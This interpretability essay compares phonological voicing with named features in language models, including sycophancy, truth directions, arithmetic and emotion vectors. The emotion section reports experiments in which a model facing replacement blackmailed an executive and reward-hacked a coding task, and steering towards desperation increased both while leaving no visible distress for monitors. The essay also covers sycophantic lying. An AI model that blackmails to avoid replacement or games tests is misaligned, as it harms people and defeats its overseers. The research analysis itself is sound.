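| the label [voice] | VOT falls to just above zero | vibration starts well before the release |
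| vocal fold vibration | vibration starts before the release | vibration starts before the release |
| absence of aspiration | VOT falls to just above zero | little change |

The researchers would have to fix λ in advance, for example at 1, the average difference between the two groups. Otherwise, they could adjust it until the English /p/ had whatever VOT suited their account, from long to negative. They would also need a network trained on both languages, because one trained only on English may not represent how Spanish speakers realise the label.

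Results for closure length and pitch need careful interpretation. The number of 20-millisecond vectors stays the same, so the vocoder can move the release within the consonant but can barely lengthen the consonant as a whole. Pitch differs mainly in the following vowel, whose vectors the original experiment did not edit. Unchanged pitch could therefore mean either that *v* is unrelated to pitch or that the researchers edited the wrong vectors.

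The reverse experiment would change the cues in the sound and observe the network. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (2024) shows one way to make the sounds, changing the VOT of the word *bay* by shifting when its loudness rises. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) used a graded series from /l/ to /r/ to look for the parts of wav2vec 2.0 that adapt to the surrounding sounds. Researchers could vary VOT and pitch separately and measure whether the two cues move the activations in the same direction.

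### The label or the sound?

The /p/ in *speak* has the same label as the /p/ in *peak*, but it resembles the /b/ in *beak* because it is unaspirated. In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) trained one probe on HuBERT to group *speak* with *peak*, and another to group it with *beak*. To stop the first probe from simply detecting the [s], they made it distinguish these stops from other sounds that follow [s].

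Both probes were almost perfect in some layers, so the activations contain enough information for either grouping. But the probes also did better than chance on a HuBERT with random weights. Unexpectedly, the label probe did better than the aspiration probe on this network and on one trained on sounds other than speech. Neither network had learned English phonemes, so the probes probably used an acoustic shortcut. Martin and colleagues suggest that the stops in *speak* and *beak* may have had different VOTs in their recordings, which all came from one speaker.

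Other work confirms that speech networks preserve differences between realisations of a phoneme. In *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) modelled each phoneme as several clusters instead of one. Their method gave the best results on four of five speech datasets, including recordings of non-native speakers and people with speech disorders. Averaging all examples of /p/ would hide such clusters.

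Networks may also rely on different cues from people. In *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities*, Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of wav2vec 2.0 on Hindi stops. The English-trained version distinguished voiced from voiceless stops about as well as the Hindi-trained one, but the Hindi-trained version's accuracy on aspiration was 25% higher. English listeners, by contrast, usually find Hindi aspiration easier than Hindi voicing. The comparison is imperfect because the Hindi version had started from the English one, but it shows that good performance on voicing need not mean that a network distinguishes voicing as English speakers do.

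A good fit to PanPhon's labels also does not show that a network uses those labels. Breiss and Gauthier (2025), in *Do speech models use phonological features?*, measured how closely rival feature systems could be aligned with the activations of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The systems differed little in overall fit but led to different kinds of errors on new data. It also remains open whether English /b/ and /p/ differ in [voice] or [spread glottis], because TIMIT gave Choi and colleagues no usable sets for [spread glottis].

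### Three directions for three positions

The vector for one moment in a recording also contains information about the neighbouring sounds. In a March 2026 follow-up, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues took the vector from the middle of each sound. They computed separate voicing directions for the previous, current and next sounds, each based on whether that sound was voiced.

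The three directions were nearly at right angles to each other. The directions for neighbouring sounds were shorter on average, and those for sounds two places away were shorter still. At a boundary between a voiceless and a voiced sound, the signal for "the next sound is voiced" fell as the signal for "the current sound is voiced" rose, and the two crossed about where human transcribers had marked the boundary.

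Using separate directions for the previous and current sounds keeps their voicing distinct. If they shared one direction, a voiced sound followed by a voiceless one would add the same amount to it as the reverse order, so the network could not distinguish which sound was voiced.

The voicing of the previous, current and next sounds is three features for someone building a detector, because a detector for the current sound's voicing will largely miss that of its neighbours. But the three may share a mechanism. The network might identify a consonant's voicing once and copy the result to the neighbouring positions, using different directions to represent it, so that the features have one origin. Or they might have several origins, with the network inferring the next consonant's voicing from the length of a vowel and the previous consonant's voicing from the vowel's pitch.

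The directions for different phonological features overlap in much the same pattern at every position. This is consistent with copying, because a rotation can line up two sets of vectors if the angles within them match. But [m] is both nasal and voiced wherever it occurs, so the averages for the two features would overlap at every position even if the network worked out each position separately.

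An intervention could help test whether the "previous sound is voiced" signal in a vowel depends on the current-sound direction in the consonant before it. Researchers could remove that direction from the consonant in an early layer, then check whether the signal weakens in the vowel in later layers. Choi and colleagues did not steer the directions for different positions.

A much smaller network shows how one rule can produce many directions. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a network that reads a word as a list of phonemes and repeats it. The later a phoneme comes in the word, the smaller its contribution to the network's state and the further its direction has rotated. They tested this by changing one phoneme in the state, for example to turn *ant* into *ast*:

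new state = old state + *R*(*p*)*s*(*p*)(new phoneme − old phoneme)

Here *s*(*p*) scales the change down for later positions *p*, and *R*(*p*) rotates it by angles that grow in proportion to *p*. This rule produced the intended word more often than a rule without rotation or a method that gave each position its own part of the state. One could describe each phoneme as having many directions, or one direction and a rule for rotating it. The result shows that counting directions can overstate the number of separate parts, but it does not show that WavLM works this way, because this network receives symbols instead of sound and counts positions from the start of the word.

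### Recognising sounds from their features

The directions are useful for transcribing speech. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* measures how strongly each moment of a recording points along each phonological direction, then chooses the sound whose PanPhon labels fit best. The method needs less than a minute of labelled speech, and its performance hardly fell when the training data shrank from 4,620 utterances to 18.

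The method can also recognise sounds that were absent from its training data. When the researchers supplied the correct boundaries between sounds in VoxAngeles, the error was 6.4 for sounds that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for new ones. This measure penalises confusing [b] with [p] less than confusing [b] with a vowel. These results are stronger evidence of transfer than the analogy scores, because the method has to choose a particular sound. On TIMIT, where it also had to find the boundaries, its error was 22.9, compared with 7.2 for a network fully trained on the same labelled speech.

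The voicing direction can support good transcription even if it doesn't track voicing alone. The voiced sounds in this study include vowels, so the direction partly separates vowels from voiceless consonants. The researchers also added separate directions for closure and release, which are not among PanPhon's features.

Removing a property from a network can be harder than detecting it. *AudioSAE* reports that erasing a concept required removing 19 to 27% of the features in its sparse autoencoders. A voicing direction could therefore detect voicing well even if much of the information about voicing lay elsewhere in the network.

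### When [s] and [z] count as the same

Besides [z] and [s], the English plural ending has a third form, [ɪz], as in *dishes*. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a speech network treats these as one ending or three. The researchers compared wav2vec 2.0 with a projection of its activations trained to recognise words. The projection keeps whatever helps to group recordings of the same word and separate them from recordings of other words.

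They then tried equations such as

*lips* ≈ *lip* + (*daughters* − *daughter*)

Success depended strongly on whether the two endings sounded alike in the original network's representations, but hardly at all in the projection. The change from *daughter* to *daughters* therefore also worked in the projection for *lip*, whose plural ending has a different value of [voice]. It even worked for pairs such as *though* and *those*, which resemble a word and its plural but are unrelated in that way.

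Gauthier and colleagues added the same kind of change to *bay* and checked whether the result was closer to *bays*, which follows the rule for the ending, or to *base*, which does not. For most of the 35 sets of words they tested this way, the result was always closer to the word that followed the rule. The projection had therefore not simply lost the difference between [s] and [z], and the direction seems to represent "add the ending that fits the previous sound".

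In word recognition, [s] and [z] can be two realisations of one ending, because the sound before them makes the difference predictable. But the same difference distinguishes *bus* from *buzz*. Someone who studied only the projection might find one feature for the ending, although the original network splits it by voicing and by whether the word is a noun or a verb.

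## Named features in language models that split and that hold together

Researchers looking for voicing in a speech network can start from linguists' list of voiced sounds, but nobody has a similar list for "sycophancy" or "desperation". If one of these names covers several things inside a language model, the model may produce one behaviour in several ways, or the name may already have covered several behaviours.

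Three findings are easy to confuse:

- Different inputs change one internal variable, as *these* and *-s* might when a model writes *are*.
- Different internal variables have the same effect, as when each of those cues has its own route to *are*.
- One name covers different effects. A direction named "plural" might change the verb if researchers fit it on some phrases, and the tense if they fit it on others.

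The first two still allow someone to intervene through the name, at least for the outcomes tested. The third does not.

### Sycophancy: agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users too readily or to flatter them. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models claims such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and distinguished three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model accepts a false claim even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. In genuine agreement, it accepts a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it tells the user something like "You are fantastic", whether or not the claim is true.

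They used nine sets of simple arithmetic problems and facts, and calculated a direction for each behaviour from differences between average activations. In layers 2 to 10 of their main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both.

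They then steered three models with these directions. The table shows how much each behaviour changed, in percentage points averaged over all layers. The number in brackets is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
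| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

Most of the side effects were small. The main exception was praise in Llama, where the side effect was larger than the intended effect of steering sycophantic agreement in the same model.

The separation was less clear in long conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief. Steering Qwen3-30B with the sycophantic direction made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the number of times it changed its position rose by nearly the same amount with both, 0.14 for the sycophantic direction and 0.10 for the genuine one.

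Praise and agreement are clearly separable, but praising someone and accepting a wrong sum are also different things to write, so "sycophancy" was too broad a name for them. This differs from voicing, where listeners report the same /b/ for physically different sounds. Earlier researchers could still steer "sycophancy" as a whole because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues explain, a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour.

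The two kinds of agreement are more like voicing, because in both the model repeats the user's answer. One might conclude that the model has two mechanisms for agreeing. But suppose a network represents only whether it is agreeing, along a direction *a*, and whether its answer is correct, along a direction *b* at right angles to *a*. Genuine agreement is then *a* + *b*, and sycophantic agreement is *a* − *b*. If all four combinations of agreeing and being correct are equally common, subtracting averages gives two directions whose cosine is

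(|*a*|² − |*b*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*b*|²)

The cosine is 1 in early layers, where the network has not yet computed whether the answer is correct, and 0 where *a* and *b* are equally long. This is close to what Vennemeyer and colleagues found, yet the invented network has only one variable for agreeing. Steering would also look selective, because adding *a* − *b* pushes the network towards both agreeing and being wrong, which oppose each other when the user is right. A better test would be to fit a direction for agreement on matters of taste, where no answer is correct. If steering with it increased both kinds of agreement, they would share a variable.

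Vennemeyer and colleagues also reason that if one mechanism produced all the behaviours, changing one direction should change them all. This follows only if the direction lies before the point where the behaviours separate. For example, a single tendency to please users could produce both agreement and praise, but changing the praise direction after the two had separated would not change agreement.

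Some of the same researchers argue in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) that praise and subtler forms of validation reflect "the same underlying tendency to flatter and affirm users". That could be true even if the directions are separate. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) suggests the reverse, that one sycophantic behaviour may have several origins. A model might agree with a user to keep the peace, through a combination of traits such as gentleness and dependence, or to win approval, through liveliness and a lack of sincerity. These hypotheses still need testing.

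### Truth: from one direction to several

In 2023, several groups reported that probes could classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. But a probe fitted on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" could fail on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this with two directions, one that separates true from false statements in general and one along which true and false statements switch sides when the sentences are negated.

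Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe gets the order wrong every time. Probes fitted on affirmative statements scored about 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but did well in the middle layers.

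The two directions explain the reversal. Let *g* be the general direction and *q* the one that depends on negation, at right angles to each other. The difference between true and false statements is proportional to *g* + *q* for affirmative sentences and to *g* − *q* for negated ones. A probe fitted on the first and applied to the second therefore gives a result proportional to

(*g* + *q*)ᵀ(*g* − *q*) = |*g*|² − |*q*|²

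If *q* is longer, the probe classifies true statements as false. In layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and *g* for about 10%. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, *g* accounted for more than *q*. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes one stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

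A likely explanation is that early layers represent whether the city and the country go together, and only later layers take account of *not*. If so, truth in these simple statements resembles voicing, since the model turns different evidence from affirmative and negated sentences into one quantity. But Poulis and colleagues only read the activations, so their results do not show that the model uses this quantity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that the failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe.

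#### Harder statements and different questions

A truth direction can transfer to very different kinds of statements, but it does not always do so. At layer 25, a probe fitted on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities. But a probe fitted on statements that count two cities in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe fitted on such lists scored 0.82, so the information was present but the two-city probe did not detect it.

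The failures on harder arithmetic are less informative. A probe fitted on three-step sums scored only 0.59 on other three-step sums when the prompt asked whether they were correct. The model may not have computed the answers, in which case no probe could detect them. Harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out an effect of length.

The direction also depended on the prompt. For simple facts, the direction fitted on bare statements became almost perpendicular to the one fitted on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?", but directions fitted after differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other. Perhaps the model represents a statement's truth differently when it is about to classify the statement as correct or incorrect.

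#### Different kinds of falsehood

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes fitted on any one kind transferred well to the others but failed almost entirely on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

One kind of lie was sycophantic. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a made-up biography of a user who was an expert and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a sycophantic lie when the model changed its original answer to the one the user preferred.

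For the other kind, the researchers asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted *true* statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe fitted on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the model still represented literal truth and that the researchers had reversed the labels. The name "lying" is too broad here because it covers both saying something false and defying what the user expects.

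Sycophantic lies are harder to explain away, because they contradict the model's own earlier answer. Chat training seems to be part of the reason that probes fitted on other kinds of truth do poorly on them. These probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in versions of Llama 70B and 8B without chat training, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

A probe fitted on all the kinds of data together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions as well as specific ones. But a general direction need not be a common internal variable. Suppose each of five kinds of truth has its own direction, all at right angles:

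*w* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄ + *e*₅

If nothing else varies, *w* picks out all five kinds of lie perfectly, even though it is about 63 degrees from each kind's direction and the five kinds share no variable in the network. A monitor could still use *w*, as long as the model does not start producing a sixth kind of lie.

Steering gave some support to this explanation. Ying and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Adding directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log of the probability ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. Adding the general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also note that the general direction mixes factual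 truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the preference even more. All these directions separate true from false, but they have opposite effects on factual answers, so they are not interchangeable for making a model more truthful.

Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines between directions explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. Cosines that gave more weight to directions along which the activations vary explained 98%. Some earlier reports of nearly perpendicular truth directions may therefore have understated how much the directions share.

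### Addition: two routes that need each other

Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, a case they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer and arrives at "near 92". The other calculates the last digit exactly, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and leads to "ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

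When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the one. Their diagram of the calculation did not show this method. Sutter and colleagues failed to confirm a carrying variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which is a separate reason to be cautious about the model's description, though their result concerns a different model.

Haiku therefore adds by two routes, each supplying a different part of the answer, so neither can produce 95 alone. They resemble one speaker opening the glottis and tightening the vocal folds for a single /p/ more than they resemble the early and late vibration of different English speakers' /b/. Even the /p/ comparison is imperfect, because both of the speaker's actions help to stop the vibration. Whether the two routes count as one mechanism or two depends on whether one wants to explain the whole sum or only its last digit.

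The last-digit feature does hold together across very different inputs. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6, lasted about 39 minutes and so would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, so it used the same internal variable for the citation as for a plain sum.

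The effect of the features for 4 + 5 depends on context. In the expression (4 + 5) × 3, they push the model towards writing 9, but they also feed the multiplication that produces 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger. Strengthening the "4 + 5" features would therefore not have the same result in every prompt.

Researchers disagree about how language models do arithmetic in general. The rival accounts include a "bag of heuristics", digit-by-digit calculation in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), and trigonometry in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). Trigonometry can add last digits if each digit is a position on a circle, spaced 36 degrees apart. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 6 +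 9.

A circle and a memorised table give the same last digit for every sum, so correct answers cannot distinguish them, but interventions could. Turning the circle by 36 degrees would shift every answer's last digit by one, while removing the table's entry for 6 + 9 would spoil that sum and leave 6 + 8 intact. The accounts may also describe different models, or the same calculation at different levels of detail. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) follows the information from layer to layer, and a table in one layer could supply the input to a circle in another. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) proposes that different operations share one internal frame for numbers, which would still allow separate routes for calculating with them.

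### Concepts shared across languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The written words have almost nothing in common, but the model seemed to use many of the same features in all three languages to represent smallness and to find an opposite. Separate features tracked the language and led the model to answer *large*, *grand* or 大.

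This is a good candidate for different inputs changing one internal variable, because the researchers swapped parts of the process between languages. When they suppressed the features for opposites and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages, matching the language of the prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing only the language features changed the language of the answer.

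The swaps worked as the names predict. If the "opposite" features merely pushed the model towards the English word *large*, the model would have answered the French and Chinese prompts in English.

The sharing is incomplete, though. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three diagrams of the features with the most influence on the answer. The synonym features also had to be six times as strong as in their original prompt, so the researchers may have found only part of the process. English also had a privileged role, since the features for saying "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalent.

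A broader comparison of the features active on paragraphs and their translations found the most overlap in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to each language. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese. Negation and truth follow a similar pattern, with different inputs represented separately in early layers and together in later ones. Someone looking for a single mechanism at the first or last layer would probably have found three separate ones.

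### Emotions: many inputs and several behaviours

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors respond to a much wider range of text than the stories might suggest. The "sad" vector was active on a message about a dog's death that did not mention sadness. The "terrified" vector became more active in later layers when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol instead of 1,000, although the user said they felt great.

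The vectors also affected what the model did. In one test, the model learned that a company was about to replace it and discovered an executive's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another, it had a programming task whose tests it could pass only by exploiting a flaw in them (reward hacking). The table shows the results at a steering strength of 0.05, measured as a fraction of the activations' average size.

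| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Reward hacking on one task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 30% |
| towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The "desperate" vector thus meets two requirements at once. Many inputs activate it, and changing it alters different behaviours in the direction its name would lead one to expect. (The blackmail test used an early version of the model, because the final version too often recognised it as a test.)

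More desperation and less calm seem to be two separate variables. They raised reward hacking equally on this task but affected the model's writing differently. With less calm, the model broke into capitals and exclamations. With more desperation, it reasoned in an ordinary tone, so someone monitoring the text for signs of distress would have missed it. But the two vectors may overlap. Removing each one's component along the other before steering would show whether either has an effect of its own.

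Not every emotion behaved so regularly, and a direction's label can fit its effects at one strength but not at another. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports other experiments in which steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

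#### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, whoever it belongs to. This suggests that the "desperate" vector tracks something narrower than the model's own state. They also looked for a direction representing an emotion that a character continues to have while talking about something else. A classifier did well on the dialogues they had made for this purpose, but in ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The model may instead retrieve such states through attention when they are needed, in which case no direction would be constantly active.

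They also varied the emotions of the two speakers in a dialogue separately. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's, although the 171 emotions were arranged in much the same way in both sets. Swapping the human and the assistant made little difference, so the directions distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, not the human from the assistant. As with the voicing of neighbouring sounds in speech networks, a monitor would need separate directions for the two speakers' emotions, even if the model learned one system of emotions and uses it for both.

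Sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separate directions, but these vectors may also give them a common origin. Steering towards "loving" made the model more sycophantic. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, the steered model encouraged the belief and called it a gift, so it both agreed and praised. But Sofroniew and colleagues gave each reply a single sycophancy score. Scoring agreement and praise separately would show whether one vector reliably raises both.

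#### Words and faces

Models that take images as well as text allow a harder test. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They extracted vectors for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures such as photographs of faces. Within a model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

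Yet when the researchers added the vectors as a model processed an image of a face, text vectors changed the predicted emotion about as much as image vectors did. In one model, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces on average but the predicted gender for only 2%, so steering did not simply disrupt the model.

This could be two variables with the same effect, or one variable that both vectors partly contain. Suppose each vector has length 1 and a component of 0.5 along a shared direction *c*, and their remaining parts are orthogonal. Their cosine is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, within the range that Xing and colleagues found. If later layers respond only to *c*, the vectors have the same effect despite their low cosine. Holding the activations fixed along *c*, as in the test with *these* and *-s*, would distinguish the two explanations.

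Of these cases, this is the most similar to voicing. A frown and a sentence about an insult are different cues to anger, and the model gives both the same label. As with the cues to /b/, similar effects on the label do not show whether the cues merge, or where.

The choice of pictures also mattered more than the choice of model. With one collection of photographs, the vector for disgust was near the one for happiness and fear was near anger, while with most other sources disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise. A vector named "disgust" can therefore depend noticeably on whose examples the researchers used.

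#### An attempt to replicate

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training, to repeat part of the Anthropic study. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude and followed the original procedure as closely as possible. In both models, the main difference between emotions was how pleasant they are, and this difference correlated with human ratings at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude.

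The second main difference, between calm and excited emotions, correlated with human ratings at 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude. But in Gemma this held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Much of the arrangement was also present in Gemma's representations of single words, before it had processed any context. So an orderly arrangement of emotions is weak evidence of an elaborate mechanism behind them.

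Hollowell did not test steering, so the effects on blackmail and reward hacking have still been shown in only one model. The study also found that at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content of their own, which is a problem for anyone naming vectors by their strongest responses. Even in documents containing the word for the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

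*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) provides more evidence that emotion steering transfers between languages. A learned intervention shifted a model's represented emotion by about 50 percentage points in Hindi, the weakest language tested, and by more than 80 for German theatre texts. The paper describes the emotional directions as "distributed and redundant", so removing one might leave much of the emotion in place even though adding it reliably has an effect.

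#### Character traits

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found directions for 240 character traits, including *dramatic* and *acerbic*. For each trait, it instructed a model to show the trait or to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of replies. Such a vector can steer a model well even if the trait usually arises through a different mechanism. A model that is acerbic because someone asked it to be may differ internally from one that becomes acerbic after an hour of insults. To find out, researchers would have to fit a vector on one kind of conversation and block it in the other.

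*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats persona vectors as a summary of the model's representation, not a full account of the mechanism. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits two models and reports that the standard procedure could not extract directions for certain traits, but that a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model could recover one. Failing to find a direction is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the trait. The audit also found that pairs of traits can interfere when researchers steer both, so a vector that works reliably alone may have a different effect in combination.

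## Where the comparison with phonology fails

Voicing shows that a label can be useful even when its physical realisations differ, but this does not make names such as "desperation" or "refusal" equally safe. [voice] has support that most names in interpretability lack, and its cues stay together for reasons that do not apply to a network. In one respect, the prospects for networks are better than the comparison suggests, because researchers can do experiments on a network that nobody can do on a listener.

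### Evidence that does not come from the sound

A linguist can work out much of a language's feature system without measuring recordings. The algorithms in Mayer and Daland's *A method for projecting features from observed sets of phonological classes* take only lists of sounds that behave alike and assign feature values that fit them. Suppose a language has /p/, /b/, /t/ and /d/, and its sound patterns group /b/ with /d/ and also /b/ with /p/. If every sound must have a plus or a minus for each group, /b/ gets two pluses, /t/ gets two minuses, and /d/ and /p/ get one of each. These are the usual values of [voice] and [labial], although the algorithms have no information about vocal folds or lips.

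Sound patterns also do not always match the phonetics. In Sanskrit, /s/ changed after *r*, *u*, *k* or *i*, and no conventional feature system picks out just those four sounds. *Phonotactic knowledge and phonetically unnatural classes* (Gallagher 2019) describes a group of sounds in South Bolivian Quechua that is active in the language but makes little phonetic sense. Mayer and Daland summarise the case as a voiced fricative behaving like a voiceless stop, so a linguist who only measured the sound would put it in the wrong group.

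Linguists can therefore keep [voice] even though it is realised in different ways. If researchers name a feature based only on the passages that activate it, and the name turns out to cover several mechanisms, they have no other reason to group those mechanisms together, and they can't defend the name by pointing out that linguists kept [voice] despite similar variety.

Some network labels have a second source of evidence. Verb agreement provides one for grammatical number, and Hollowell could compare emotion vectors with people's ratings of emotions. The comparison with phonology is weaker for a label like "deception", because people may disagree about which cases count as deception before they look at any network.

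### What keeps the cues together

Speakers of different languages have similar larynxes, and all need listeners to understand them. Both facts limit how independently the cues to voicing can vary, whichever theory of voicing is right. A network's correlations come from its training data and from what its training rewarded, so they may not hold on new kinds of input or after further training.

Some labels for directions may not stay accurate through a single conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks directions for properties such as factuality through simulated conversations. Information that a model represented as factual at the start could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. These changes affected information relevant to the conversation, but generally not generic information. Someone who tested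 a factuality monitor with general-knowledge questions could therefore miss the reversal.

Even if several realisations of a named feature always occur together in testing, they may not do so in use. Training may still link them, since one variable that serves several purposes takes up less of the network than several separate ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features for opposites in English, French and Chinese may be an example. But this possibility is only a reason to look for shared variables, and researchers would have to look again after each round of training.

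### What counts as a realisation in a network?

In speech, a realisation of [voice] is a physical event that passes between two people. The speaker produces it, the listener interprets it, and a phonetician can record it on the way. A language model reads text, forms internal states and writes text with a single set of weights. At least three things could therefore count as realisations of a named feature such as "plural subject":

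| Candidate | Example | Closest counterpart in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Input patterns | *these*, the ending *-s* | the cues a listener hears |
| Internal states | activation along one or more directions | states of the speaker's or listener's brain |
| Output behaviour | writing *are* or *they* | the sounds a speaker makes |

A speech sound is both the speaker's output and the listener's input, so measuring it tells us something about both. In a network, the inputs that activate a direction may have little to do with the outputs it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this in two Gemma 2 models. For each SAE feature, they listed the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if converted straight into output. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model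 the neutral words "In my experience,", strengthened the feature, and measured how much this promoted a token on the list.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word *primary* and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues strengthened it greatly, the model just repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. The middle layers may still be important, because both scores depend on particular words, and a concept such as refusal has no fixed list of words.

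We therefore cannot infer what a direction does from what activates it, or how many internal mechanisms it has from how many output behaviours it produces. For questions about mechanisms, internal states are the best counterpart of realisations, while input patterns are cues and outputs are effects. For example, *these keys* contains two cues to "plural subject". The feature has one realisation if both cues change the same internal variable, and two otherwise.

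The convention is imperfect because a model also takes its own earlier words as input. A "perhaps" at the start of an answer is an effect when the model produces it and then a cue for everything that follows.

### Measuring without the label

A phonetician can measure the voice onset time of a stop without knowing whether linguists call it voiced. But a direction computed as a difference between averages depends on how someone labelled the examples, so using it to separate the same examples does not confirm the label.

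Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, where they looked for a direction for the doubt that a model's answers express. They used Llama 3.1 70B to score the doubt in each answer, then computed the direction from the highest- and lowest-scoring cases. They also used a language model to judge whether steering with this direction changed the expressed doubt. If such judges tend to treat long answers as doubtful, for example, that bias could affect both steps. Ji and colleagues therefore checked their findings with a direction extracted by another method.

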